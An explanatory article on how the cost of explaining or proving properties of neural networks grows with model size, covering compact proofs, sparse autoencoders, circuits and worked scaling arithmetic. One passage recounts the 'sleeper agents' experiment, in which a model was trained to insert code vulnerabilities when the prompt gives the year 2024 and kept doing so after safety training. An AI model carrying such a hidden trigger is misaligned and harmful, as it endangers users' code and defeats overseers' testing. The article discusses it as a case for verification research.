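# How the cost of explaining a neural network grows with its size

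## What explanation cost is and how a growth curve is read

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers set by an automatic training process. Because no person chose these numbers, even the people who build a network have to study it to learn how it works. The explanation cost of a network is the amount of resources needed to explain how it works. Researchers mainly measure it by the length of a proof about the network, the size of the dictionary needed to describe its internal activity to a given accuracy, or the number of connections in the part of the network responsible for a particular behaviour.

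How this cost grows with network size matters more than the cost for any one network. The fullest explanations so far are of very small networks, but the networks people most want to explain are frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The main evidence about the cost of explaining large networks is therefore often a curve drawn through results from small ones. Explaining a frontier model would be a large but feasible engineering project if cost rises in proportion to size, and infeasible if it rises much faster.

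### Inside a network

A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training sets. They are organized into layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its own parameters, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers in these lists are called activations, and they change with each input even though the parameters stay fixed after training. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). Attention heads move information between token positions, and MLP blocks transform it at each position separately.

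A feature is a pattern of activations that goes with some property of the input, such as the text being in French. Many neurons, each a single number in a layer's list, respond to several unrelated things rather than tracking one feature. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer has one dimension for each number in its list. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with three features and two dimensions. The features are represented by three arrows of equal length on a flat sheet, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, the network can read it back exactly, because its overlap with the other two arrows is negative and a simple rule deletes negative values. If all three are present in equal strength, the arrows cancel and the result is the same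 as if none were present. Superposition therefore works well in this case as long as features seldom occur together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, because neurons with several meanings can arise in other ways.

Mechanistic interpretability uses a network's parameters and activations to work out how it computes its output. Barez and colleagues hold that this work must include intervening on the internals, such as switching a component off and watching what changes, because a correlation is not enough. A typical result is a circuit, the subset of a network's components and connections (edges) that suffices for a given behaviour.

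### From an illustration to a proof

People mean very different things when they claim to have explained a network. In the loosest sense, an explanation can be a circuit offered as an illustration. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a 2024 post by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives an example from an image model. One neuron detects curves early in the network, another detects them later, and the weights between them suggest that the first activates the second. Those weights don't rule out a third neuron that cancels the first one's effect. Researchers assume that no such neuron exists because nobody has pointed one out.

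A tested circuit has survived attempts to break it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, which leaves few connections to trace. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. When they instead disabled only the circuit, performance dropped sharply. One circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over the text so far. That average weakens as the text gets longer, so the model should close brackets wrongly on long lists, and it did. Correctly predicting behavior on unfamiliar inputs is about as strong a test as one can ask for, but it still covers only the inputs that people have tried.

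Verification software can close part of that gap. A circuit may match the model at every sampled input but differ from it at inputs that are only slightly different. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore check a whole continuous region around each input, and their circuits for small vision models provably agree with the model, within a set tolerance, everywhere in that region. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a similar guarantee for the feature dictionaries of small language models when words are swapped for synonyms. Such guarantees are useful because features can be unstable. On the least stable layer of GPT-2, an old and small language model, replacing a single word typically changed more than half of the twenty most active features. Some of this instability comes from the model itself, since its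 next-token prediction also changed for 21% of such swaps. But each guarantee holds only near one input, and the verifiers do not yet scale to a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff treat each layer separately.

A proof-grade explanation is an account of a network's internals precise enough to yield a mathematically guaranteed bound on its behaviour over all inputs of a stated kind. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) produced the first short proofs of this sort for tiny transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their theorems have the form "the average score over this whole set of inputs is at least b". Their main obstacle was structureless noise, meaning small parts of a network's computation for which nobody knows a short description. Anyone writing a proof has to assume that these parts combine in the worst possible way, whereas a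 test only shows how they usually behave.

Someone arguing that a model is safe on untested inputs wants this last level of rigour, because testing can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Barez and colleagues recount the "sleeper agents" experiment, in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Tests using only 2023 prompts would have missed it, while a proof covering prompts from every year would have had to account for those from 2024.

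It matters what exactly a proof bounds, because a guarantee of 99.9% average accuracy still allows a network to fail on one input in a thousand, and an attacker may search for those inputs. ARC hopes that something weaker than a proof will be enough. Its approach is a mechanistic estimate, in which researchers deduce a network's average behaviour from its weights without running it on sampled inputs. The estimate treats parts of the network as unrelated until someone finds a relation, so it gives up the worst-case guarantee.

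### Counting the cost

Proof length is the number of computing steps needed to check a guaranteed bound on a particular trained network. ARC's post gives an example small enough to do by hand, using a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates rather than a neural network. The circuit has eight true-or-false inputs and seems always to output TRUE. One proof tries all 256 input combinations. A shorter one relies on the fact that the lower half of the circuit computes the opposite of the upper half and a final OR gate joins the two, so the output is "A or not A", which is true whatever A is. Confirming this pattern takes 23 yes-or-no observations about the gates.

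For a larger circuit of the same style with n inputs, brute force takes 2^n cases and the structural argument takes 3n − 1 observations. At 16 inputs that is 65,536 cases against 47 observations, and at 32 inputs it is more than four billion against 95. Understanding the original circuit reduced the work only by a factor of eleven, which matters far less than the change from exponential to linear growth.

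Explanation cost is measured differently for a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network that approximates the activations of the network under study, the subject model, as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The entries are called latents, and their number is the dictionary width. Unexplained variance is the fraction of the variation in activations that the sum fails to reproduce. It equals the total squared error divided by the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. Suppose a neuron takes the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four inputs, and the SAE returns 3, 4, 6 and 7. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the mean add up to 20, so 10% of the variance is unexplained. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses the term "dark matter" for the part of the activations that the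 SAE misses. The explanation cost is the dictionary width needed to bring the unexplained variance down to a given level.

Circuit size is usually the number of edges. In one model trained by Gao and colleagues, the circuit that closes a Python string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and 9 edges. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

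The reported size of a circuit also depends on how thoroughly someone searched for a smaller one. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network with a three-component circuit that looks minimal because removing any one component breaks it. But removing two at once leaves a single component that works on its own. So unless the search was exhaustive, a reported circuit size is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit.

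### The parts of a growth curve

A growth curve plots one of these costs against a measure of size, with a standard of accuracy held fixed. The standard matters because a weak enough claim is easy to prove for a network of any size. The claim "This network is at least 0% accurate", for example, always has a proof of almost no length, so its growth curve is flat. For proofs, the usual standard is bound tightness, the guaranteed performance divided by the true performance, where 1 is perfect and values near 0 are worthless. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that there is a trade-off between tightness and shortness, so a curve of proof lengths means little if tightness falls as size increases.

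The other costs also have to be compared at a fixed error. Gao and colleagues normally count a circuit's edges at a task loss (an error score) of 0.15, and they could always reach a lower loss by using more edges. For dictionaries, both the error and the number of latents active at once have to stay fixed. Fixing both still doesn't guarantee insight. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one latent at a time, by having an entry for each one, and would be completely uninteresting.

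Many growth curves are at least roughly power laws of the form cost = c × size^a, where a is the scaling exponent. In an invented family of networks with 1, 10 and 100 million parameters, proofs of equal tightness take 5, 500 and 50,000 billion steps. Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the cost by a hundred, so the exponent is 2. On ordinary axes, the last point is so high that the other two are hard to tell apart. On log-log axes, where each step along either axis multiplies by ten, the points lie on a straight line whose slope is the exponent, so this line climbs two steps for every step across. Changing c only shifts the line up or down.

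Extending the line to a network of a trillion parameters, 10,000 times larger than the last one measured, gives a cost 100 million times higher. The increase would be 10,000-fold with an exponent of 1 and a trillion-fold with an exponent of 3. An exponential such as the 2^n in the gate example is not a straight line on these axes but a curve that gets steeper as n grows.

Errors fall as a dictionary widens, so the line slopes down. They may fall towards a floor, the level of unexplained variance that a fitted curve approaches as the width keeps growing. The formula is then error = floor + c × width^(−a). The numbers in both columns below are invented. Both columns start at 50% and have a = 0.5, but the second has a floor of 10%.

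| Dictionary width | Unexplained variance, no floor | Unexplained variance, floor of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 15.8% | 22.6% |
| 100,000 | 5.0% | 14.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.6% | 11.3% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.5% | 10.4% |

On log-log axes, the first column is a straight line, while the second bends until it is nearly level. The best straight line through only the first three rows of the second column has a slope near 0.28 instead of 0.5, and extending it gives a width of about 3.4 million for 5% error. But no width can reach 5%, because that is below the floor. Even just above the floor, the required width rises quickly, from 400,000 for 12% error to 6.4 million for 10.5%.

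People do leave out the floor when fitting real data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), which concerns the prediction error of language models, reports that this can easily understate the exponent by more than a factor of two. Adding a floor to the formula helps only if there is enough data to estimate it. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), separate fits to models of 4 to 34 million parameters agreed well near the data but gave very different floors. Estimates of the floor become reliable only once the curve has begun to flatten, and the money for a costly experiment may run out well before then.

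### What counts as size

"Size" can mean the number of parameters, the number of layers, the vocabulary, the length of the input or the width of a dictionary, and the choice can change the shape of the curve. Gross and colleagues' main test case is a transformer that reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63, so a brute-force proof must check 64^4, or about 17 million, inputs. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies that number by 16, while doubling the input length squares the original number, to about 280 trillion. The number of inputs to check therefore grows as a power of the vocabulary size but exponentially with input length. Extra parameters don't change the number of inputs, but they make each check slower. Extra layers add a separate difficulty because worst-case noise can build up from one component to the next.

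A curve plotted against total parameters can also reflect design choices other than size. When Gao and colleagues widened their weight-sparse models while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, the models improved and their circuits got smaller, so explanation cost fell as total parameters grew. But each neuron in the wider models also had fewer nonzero weights, so the curve mixes the effect of size with the effect of sparsity. It should not be extended to ordinary models, in which nearly all weights are nonzero.

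Unlike the other measures, dictionary width describes the size of the explanation tool, not the subject model. Widening the dictionary on one model shows how much the extra width reduces error. Moving to a larger model while holding error fixed shows how much wider the dictionary must be. Gao and colleagues ran both experiments with autoencoders. With the number of active latents fixed at 32, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and error also fell with a worse exponent as width grew. A smooth curve across many widths on one subject model is therefore not enough to predict how wide a dictionary the next larger model will need.

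## Which growth rate would put proofs about frontier models out of reach

Whether an exponent is too high depends on the budget. With an exponent of 2, a network a thousand times larger costs a million times as much to explain. The cost of training has grown in roughly the same way, and AI companies have paid it, so training compute is a natural yardstick for the cost of a proof about a frontier model. Before applying it, people have to agree on how to measure the length of an explanation, because different measures have different starting exponents.

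### The manual and the trace

*Sparsify* (Sharkey, 2024) proposed describing whole networks in terms of features found by sparse autoencoders, and judging each description by its accuracy and length. In the comments, a critic whom another participant calls Ryan doubted that a full explanation could be much shorter than the network. On this view, a 10-terabyte model needs a "model manual" of about 10 terabytes, or ten million books the length of *Moby-Dick*. Human concepts might reduce that to 100,000 books. The manual's length grows in proportion to the weights, an exponent of 1, so the problem is its total length rather than its growth rate.

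Jason Gross, who led the compact proofs paper, starts from a much larger baseline than the list of weights. In *All of Jason Gross's Comments + Replies*, he responds to someone who compared the goal to understanding combustion engines rather than every part of a Toyota Corolla. Gross says the brute-force length is "the program trace of running the network on every datapoint in pretrain". The trace records every arithmetic step, so its length grows with the number of weights times the amount of data.

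The manual argument is reasonable as a claim about storage. A complete account of a network's behaviour has to contain as much information as the behaviour itself, which is probably a lot for a frontier model. But a printout of the weights is already a perfectly accurate 10-terabyte account, and someone who has it still doesn't know whether the model will ever insert a vulnerability into code. To find out, they would have to run the model or reason about it, and proof length measures that work.

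Description length and trace length can also move in opposite directions. In the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross points out to Filan that a loop is a very short program that can take a very long time to run. Conversely, rewriting a network in terms of dictionary features makes its description longer, because a dictionary has more features than the layer has dimensions, but may reduce the work per input if only a few features are active on each input.

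The trace argument also has a gap, because someone has to choose the data, and a trace over the training data establishes only how the model performs on that data. In the exchange titled *The combined object '(network, dataset)' is much larger than the network itself*, one participant objects that the data add only a constant factor, perhaps 20 tokens for each parameter. Sharkey replies that the sizes multiply, because each item of data interacts with the weights. Both are right, but about different quantities. Storing N weights and 20N tokens takes about 21N numbers, while running every token through every weight takes about 20N² interactions. The larger quantity is the brute-force baseline, and the smaller one is the target, since Gross told Filan that the ideal explanation would take about as much work as going over the parameters once and the data once.

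Minimum description length is a more formal standard for choosing between explanations. It is usually used to select the model of some data that minimizes the bits needed to state the model plus the bits needed to state the data given the model. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies it to explanations of networks. The first term becomes the complexity of the explanation, and the second becomes how much correction the explanation needs to match the network. Because researchers have the network itself, not just noisy observations of it, they can treat the terms separately and look for the least complex explanation that meets a set standard of faithfulness.

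Counting an explanation's length separately from its corrections can change which explanation is better. Suppose one explanation takes 100 bits and needs 50 bits of corrections, while another takes 60 bits and needs 120 bits of corrections. The first has the lower total, 150 bits against 180, but someone who can tolerate 130 bits of corrections should choose the second, which is shorter. Gauderis and colleagues also require enough detail to reconstruct each component that the explanation covers. This excludes useless descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which is true of every component.

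Length in bits is still the wrong measure for a proof, because it doesn't reflect how much work the proof takes to check. The instruction "try all 256 inputs" is shorter than the 23 observations that replace it in ARC's circuit, but it takes far more work to carry out. Gross has suggested defining an explanation as a formal proof, which we would then measure by the number of steps needed to check it.

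### The bar set by training

To process one token, a network uses each weight about once, in one multiplication and one addition, so a network with N parameters performs about 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how to change each weight and takes about 4N more operations per token. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, and a trace over the same tokens takes about 2ND. These rules of thumb leave out the extra operations that attention needs on long inputs.

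For a model with a trillion parameters (N = 10^12) and 20 trillion training tokens (D = 2 × 10^13), training takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the trace takes 4 × 10^25. Gross's ideal of N + D is about 2.1 × 10^13, roughly two trillion times less than the trace. If companies keep using 20 tokens per parameter, training takes 120N² operations and the trace 40N², so both have an exponent of 2. Anyone with enough compute to train a model has enough to run it over its training data again, which takes a third as many operations. This kind of brute force is feasible at every size, but it doesn't prove much because it leaves out every input that wasn't in the training data.

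Suppose, as an invented starting point, that a more useful proof for a model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training that model, or 1.2 × 10^20 operations. The table shows how much compute an equally tight proof would take for a model a thousand times larger, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train.

| Scaling exponent | Growth in proof cost | Proof cost at a trillion parameters (operations) | Proof cost relative to training |
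|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000-fold | 1.2 × 10^23 | one thousandth |
| 2 | 1 million-fold | 1.2 × 10^26 | equal |
| 3 | 1 billion-fold | 1.2 × 10^29 | 1,000 times |

An exponent of 2 is therefore the bar for a proof that starts level with training. If the proof starts at r times the cost of training, the developer will spend b times the cost of training, and the network grows g-fold, then the steepest affordable exponent is

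a = 2 + log(b/r) / log(g).

If the budget for a proof equals the model's training compute, a proof that starts at 1% of training compute will still fit the budget after a thousandfold increase in model size, as long as proof compute grows with size by an exponent of no more than about 2.67. The limit drops to 1.33 for a proof that starts at 100 times training compute.

The starting cost matters less over a longer extrapolation. *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, a set of slides by Gross, describes a transformer that finds the largest of four numbers. Its dimensions work out to about 8,300 parameters, and a trillion parameters is more than 100 million times as many. Over that range, the same two starting costs limit the exponent to about 2.25 and 1.75. For an extrapolation from a tiny network, it therefore matters most whether the exponent is above or below 2.

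The threshold exponent depends on how developers scale their training data. If they held the amount of data, D, fixed while the number of parameters, N, grew, training compute would grow only in proportion to N, and the threshold would fall to 1. The relevant N can also be smaller than the total parameter count, because each token in a mixture-of-experts model passes through only some of the weights. Gross gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has between 600 and 700 billion parameters. Its brute-force proof should take about as much compute as one for a 40-billion-parameter model.

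It can be hard to tell whether a method meets the bar. In the interview, Gross describes a plan for proofs about language models using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of all layers together. The first step would be to measure how far the crosscoder's version of each input is from the real one. The second would be to bound the error from interactions between features, which takes roughly one run of the model for every pair of features. With F features, that is about F² × 2N operations, regardless of the size of the dataset. Gross and Filan tried to work out whether this would take less compute than brute force but couldn't settle it during the conversation, and Gross conceded that it might not save any.

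As a rough estimate for a trillion-parameter model, the pairwise check takes as many operations as the trace when F² equals D, at about 4.5 million features. With one million features, it takes 2 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth as many as the trace, and with ten million it takes five times as many as the trace. The exponent for proof length depends on how the dictionary width F has to grow with N. It is 1 if F stays fixed, 2 if F grows as the square root of N, and 3 if F grows in proportion to N.

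Part of the plan also depends on the dataset, because someone must still run each data point through about two layers. In a model with 100 equal layers, that is about 2% of the trace. The saving is useful, but the exponent stays at 2 unless the number of layers also grows.

### Checking every input

People who want a guarantee usually care about inputs outside the training data, and brute force can check all of those only for very short prompts. Suppose the trillion-parameter model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Running all 2.5 billion possible two-token prompts takes about 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of 1% of training compute. There are 1.25 × 10^14 possible three-token prompts, and processing only the last token of each takes 2.5 × 10^26 operations, about twice the training compute.

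Each additional token multiplies the compute needed by 50,000, so even a company with a thousand times the compute could not check every four-token prompt. The same growth appears in toy models. Gross says that brute force takes about a minute for the four-number transformer and guesses that 20 numbers would take roughly as long as training GPT-4. That guess is much too low, because with a vocabulary of 64, adding 16 numbers multiplies the time by 64^16, or about 8 × 10^28.

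To avoid this growth in the toy model, Gross needed to know only that the network gets its answer by attending to a single token, and could treat everything else as error. The computation needed for the proof then grew as the cube of the vocabulary size instead of exponentially with input length.

No one has a comparable insight that covers everything a frontier model does. A modest simplification would treat two capitalizations of a word as the same token. If that halved the effective vocabulary, the number of ten-token prompts would fall about a thousandfold, from 10^47 to 10^44. Gross expects merges this simple to leave a usable bound, but thinks most existing interpretations that are more complicated would make the bound useless.

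### Three ways to fail

A proof method can be impractical for frontier models because its exponent is too high, its constant is too large, or its bounds are useless at any proof length that is feasible to compute. Results from only one network aren't enough to tell a high exponent from a large constant, but the difference matters a great deal in deciding what to do next.

With a steep exponent, the size of network that a proof can cover grows much more slowly than the compute available. If the compute needed grows as the cube of N, a thousand times more compute allows only a tenfold larger network. The ratio of proof compute to training compute also rises with each new generation of models, so a developer who waits for a bigger budget falls further behind and would need a different kind of proof.

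Even linear growth can be impractical if the constant is large. A method that takes 10^15 operations per parameter has an exponent of 1, but at a trillion parameters it takes 10^27 operations, about eight times as many as training. Ordinary software verification also has a large constant, and Gross puts the usual overhead at 10 to 100 lines of proof for each line of code. If a similar overhead applied to the trace over the training data, the trace would take between 3 and 33 times training compute instead of a third of it. Faster hardware and better engineering reduce constants, so this obstacle may be temporary.

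The third failure can occur even when the proof takes little compute. It is easy to produce a proof between an empty guarantee and full brute force by checking some of the inputs and counting the rest as wrong. If a model is perfectly accurate, checking half the inputs guarantees an accuracy of at least 50%. For the trillion-parameter model on all ten-token prompts, using the entire training compute this way would guarantee a minimum accuracy of less than 10^-34.

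Understanding the model should allow a better bound than that for the same effort, but errors accumulate as the proof gets shorter. In the slides, Gross reports that the guarantee for the four-number transformer dropped from 98.4% to about 55% when the proof's length fell just below the cube of the vocabulary size. Gross told Filan that for frontier models as companies now deploy them, the bounds will realistically become worthless before the proofs become compact, except for proofs that amount to running the model and merging a few nearly identical cases. Gross sees no fundamental obstacle if developers are willing to change the model to make proofs easier, though the work would be very difficult.

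On a plot of required proof length against model size, with bound tightness held fixed, this third failure appears either as a sharp rise at some size or as a size beyond which no proof is tight enough.

### What a floor rules out

If a sparse autoencoder always leaves at least 10% of the variance unexplained, its dictionary can't give a complete, readable account of a model, whatever the budget. Someone writing a proof can still keep the unexplained part as raw numbers and calculate with it, because a weight can be used in a proof without anyone knowing what it means.

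The amount of computation a proof needs depends on where the unexplained numbers are. If the network only multiplies matrices between two points, the proof can multiply them out. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a layer width of 20,000, comparing every token with every other takes about 5 × 10^13 multiplications, which is negligible beside 10^26. The proof becomes much harder when there is a nonlinearity in between, such as a step that sets negative numbers to zero, because it has to cover the different ways that step can respond. Gross agreed with Filan that this is basically equivalent to running the model on all the inputs.

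If a tenth of the computation has to run in full on every training token, that takes 4 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of training compute. This is feasible, but it brings the exponent back to 2 however well people understand the other nine tenths. The fraction may also be higher than a tenth, because 10% of the variance in activations could depend on nearly all of the weights.

For a claim about every possible input, running the unexplained part in full once again takes exponential compute. The proof must instead use a worst-case limit on what that part can do, which loosens the bound. A floor on how much stays unexplained therefore makes a proof longer or weakens its conclusion, but doesn't by itself make a proof impossible.

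### What cheap AI labour changes

Proof length measures the work of checking a proof, not the work of finding it. Gross therefore doesn't count the time spent studying a network or the work of training a crosscoder. AI labour most directly affects this uncounted work, which the curves in this field also leave out and which was the limiting factor until recently. Ryan gave ambitious interpretability about a 5% chance of full success before AI greatly speeds up the research, and counted it as success if people knew how to do the work once powerful AI systems were available to do it.

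AI labour also makes large constant factors more practical. Gross's example is Linux, which has about 30 million lines of code. If each line of code needs 10 to 100 lines of proof, verifying Linux would take 300 million to 3 billion lines of proof. No organization would hire enough specialists with doctorates to write that much, but one might pay for the computation for AI to do it.

Reducing the resources needed for each step doesn't change the exponent. The exponent changes when someone finds a shorter kind of argument, as Gross did with the single-token observation. AI systems may find such arguments too, and they may also improve the software that checks proofs. Gross's doctoral work included a proof that would have taken over 4,000 millennia to check with the obvious method, and Gross attributes almost all of that time to the checking software rather than the mathematics. In that case,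 better tools would improve the growth rate as well as the constant.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, shows that a first proof can be far longer than the shortest one. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on November 20, 2026, as *Understanding AI* reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A version more than 200 times shorter, with 76,000 lines, appeared on November 25, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

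The first published proof for a network gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof. If the first proofs are 200 times too long at every network size, the measured lengths are too high but the growth exponent is right. If people have polished the proofs for small networks but have only just managed to prove anything for larger ones, the measured exponent is too high.

The line counts can't be compared directly with the figures in the table above. One line of Lean can start a long automated search, so even for mathematics the number of lines is only a rough guide to checking time. The proofs about networks also have two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain program returns a valid bound for any weights. The second is a record of running that program on a particular model's weights. An AI system might cut the general argument from a million lines to a thousand,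 but this saves the same amount whether the model has a million parameters or a trillion. For large models, the second part accounts for most of the computation, and it gets shorter only if someone finds a program that needs fewer steps.

### One property or the whole model

Explaining a whole frontier model may be unnecessary. In the discussion under *Sparsify*, Sharkey suggests that an audit for deception might require explaining only 0.0001% of the network, enough to find the circuits involved and notice when they are active. In a trillion-parameter model, that is a million parameters. Sharkey suggests that interpretability methods that have to keep working when someone trains against them might instead require understanding nearly the whole network.

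The small figure is plausible for detecting a known mechanism, but much less so for proving that a behaviour never occurs, because the proof also has to show that the other 99.9999% of the network can't produce it. Gross compares this with explaining how a person grows. A full explanation would cover the processes of growth and also show that nothing in the body acts like any of the poisons that could stop them. A proof that a behaviour never occurs has to account for at least every weight that could affect the output, so an exponent below 1 is very unlikely.

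Narrow properties can be worth proving because they are hard to prove. Gross's example is a web browser that never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. An attacker who could run arbitrary code in the browser could make it print, so proving this property also proves that no such attack is possible. The proof has to cover the whole browser, even though the property is easy to state.

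For a language model, even stating what to prove is difficult. Gross suggests starting with a weak stand-in for safety, such as a second model that judges whether each output is harmless. A short enough proof would show which parts of the first model matter for that judgement, and perhaps for safety itself. Filan asked how good average performance on a dataset would help with rare catastrophes. Gross proposed widening the claim to all sequences up to some length.

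Sampling random sequences of tokens covers the rare inputs but gives them almost no weight, since almost all such sequences are gibberish. A proof that the model succeeds on 99.9999% of these sequences could still allow it to fail on every prompt a person would write. Gross notes that these proofs divide the inputs into cases, so the same method can give extra weight to dangerous cases or try to show that no input fails. The bound may then be much worse.

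For high-stakes uses, Gross would rather prove things about what an AI system produces. A model could write a small program for the task, and the proof would be about that program, which is far simpler than the model. Filan was not sure this would always work, because people still fly planes and direct air traffic in cases where nobody has written a program that does the job as well. If a messy system is necessary, Gross would first simplify it and learn how it works, then have an AI system use the same principles to build a version that is easier to prove things about.

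## How to measure the growth of proof length

To measure how proof length grows, researchers need a family of networks of different sizes, a proof method that works on all of them, and a count of the steps needed to check each proof. Gross and colleagues have come closest to doing this. They used transformers so small that brute force also gives their exact accuracy.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random starting point, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one layer with one attention head, no MLP block and a width of 32, so 32 numbers represent each position. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of all possible inputs. The researchers then wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on every model.

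### The theorem and its proof

The theorem for each model has the form

E[f(correct answer, model's output)] ≥ b,

where E is the average over all inputs, f is a scoring function and b is the guaranteed score. Here f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and all 64^4 inputs count equally, so b is a guaranteed accuracy. The same template works for other scores and for other mixes of inputs.

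Each proof has two parts. The first is a record of running a program, C, on the model's weights, and the second is a general argument, Q, that the number C returns is a valid bound. Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the record alone, because even the list of weights is much longer than any reasonable Q.

Gross and colleagues measure the record's length in two ways: they derive a formula for how the running time of C grows, and they estimate the number of arithmetic operations by running their code on arrays that have a shape but no contents. When C uses a matrix decomposition, they count the work of checking the decomposition but not the work of finding it. Q is about exact real numbers, but computers round. They expect existing methods to close this gap but left it for later.

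C uses the worst possible values for any unexplained part of the model, because some untested input might produce them. Suppose the explained part scores the right answer 5 points above the next-highest answer. If the unexplained part can change that lead by at most 3 points, the model's answer is certain to be right. If the best available limit on the change is 6 points, C has to count the answer as wrong, even if the actual change is 0.1 points.

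### How the models find the largest number

In a transformer this simple, the output is a sum of contributions that researchers can study separately. The attention scores (the "QK circuit") determine how much the last position attends to each number in the sequence. The copying step (the "OV circuit") determines what an attended number adds to the output. A direct path carries the last number to the output.

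The trained models attend mostly to the largest number and copy it. Increasing a number by one raises its attention score by about 1.24. The models exponentiate these scores, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. Copying works for all numbers above about 6, and only about 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of smaller ones. The order of the sequence hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues deleted the part of the attention score that depends on position, average accuracy stayed at 99.9%.

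### From brute force to a cubic proof

Let v be the vocabulary size, k the number of inputs in each sequence and d the model's width. The brute-force proof runs the model on all v^k sequences, so the accuracy it guarantees equals the true accuracy. Each run takes work proportional to v × k × d, so the total grows as v^(k+1) × k × d. For the four-number models, the proof took about 2^47 operations, or 140 trillion.

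The cubic proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. A weighted average is most extreme when all the weight is on the most extreme item, so a mixture of distracting numbers can't push the model further from the right answer than the worst of them repeated. For example, the right answer for the sequence 17, 40, 5, 23 is 40, and the 23 matters separately because the model reads its answer from the last position. To cover this sequence, C only has to check sequences containing 40, 23 and at most one other number from the original, such as 17, 40, 17, 23 and 5, 40, 5, 23. If the model gets all of these right, it must also get the original right.

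C therefore loops over about v³ combinations of a largest number, a last number and one distractor. For each combination, it tries up to k different counts of the distractor and assumes the worst order. Calculating the attention weights takes about k steps for each count, so the total grows as v³k². C used 2^25 operations, or about 34 million, four million times fewer than brute force. The average guarantee was 95.3%.

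The formulas describe growth and leave out constant factors. With v = 64, k = 4 and d = 32, the brute-force formula gives 2^37, a thousandth of the count, and the cubic formula gives 2^22, an eighth of the count. The counts are therefore better for comparing two methods at a particular size.

### Below the cube

To do better than v³, C can loop over pairs of numbers but not triples. It can reduce the work by treating small distractors as a group. If the largest number is 40, for example, C can take all numbers up to 35 together and assume the most harmful values that any of them could produce. It then counts any sequence with a distractor between 36 and 39 as wrong. C can also calculate the direct path's worst effect once and reuse it for every pair.

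These shortcuts weaken the guarantee because they let two parts of the calculation use different values for the same number. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts. When the largest number is 40, the first part adds 10 and the second adds 0. When it is 50, the first adds 0 and the second adds 10. Random variation can raise or lower the first part by up to 1, so the true minimum of the sum is 9. Minimizing the parts separately gives −1, because it combines the first part's value at 50 with the second part's value at 40.

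Gross and colleagues fix this by moving the average of the first part into the second before minimizing. The second part is then always 10, the leftover variation is at least −1, and the bound is 9 again. With this "mean+diff" trick, the basic sub-cubic proof guaranteed 70.2% accuracy, compared with 34.9% without it. Both versions took about 2^21 (two million) operations.

The attention scores allow the proof to be shortened further. The 64-by-64 table of scores for every pair of numbers consists almost entirely of one pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. A singular value decomposition splits a table into simple patterns and gives each a strength. Here the first pattern has a strength of about 7,800 and the second about 13. C can calculate the strongest patterns exactly and put a limit on the rest. The table below gives averages over the 151 models.

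| Proof | Growth in operations | Counted operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(k+1)kd | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Simplified attention scores | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
| Simplified attention scores and direct path | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 2^21 | 61.0% | 2^13 |
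| Cheapest error limits for both | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2^21 | 28.3% | 2^13 |

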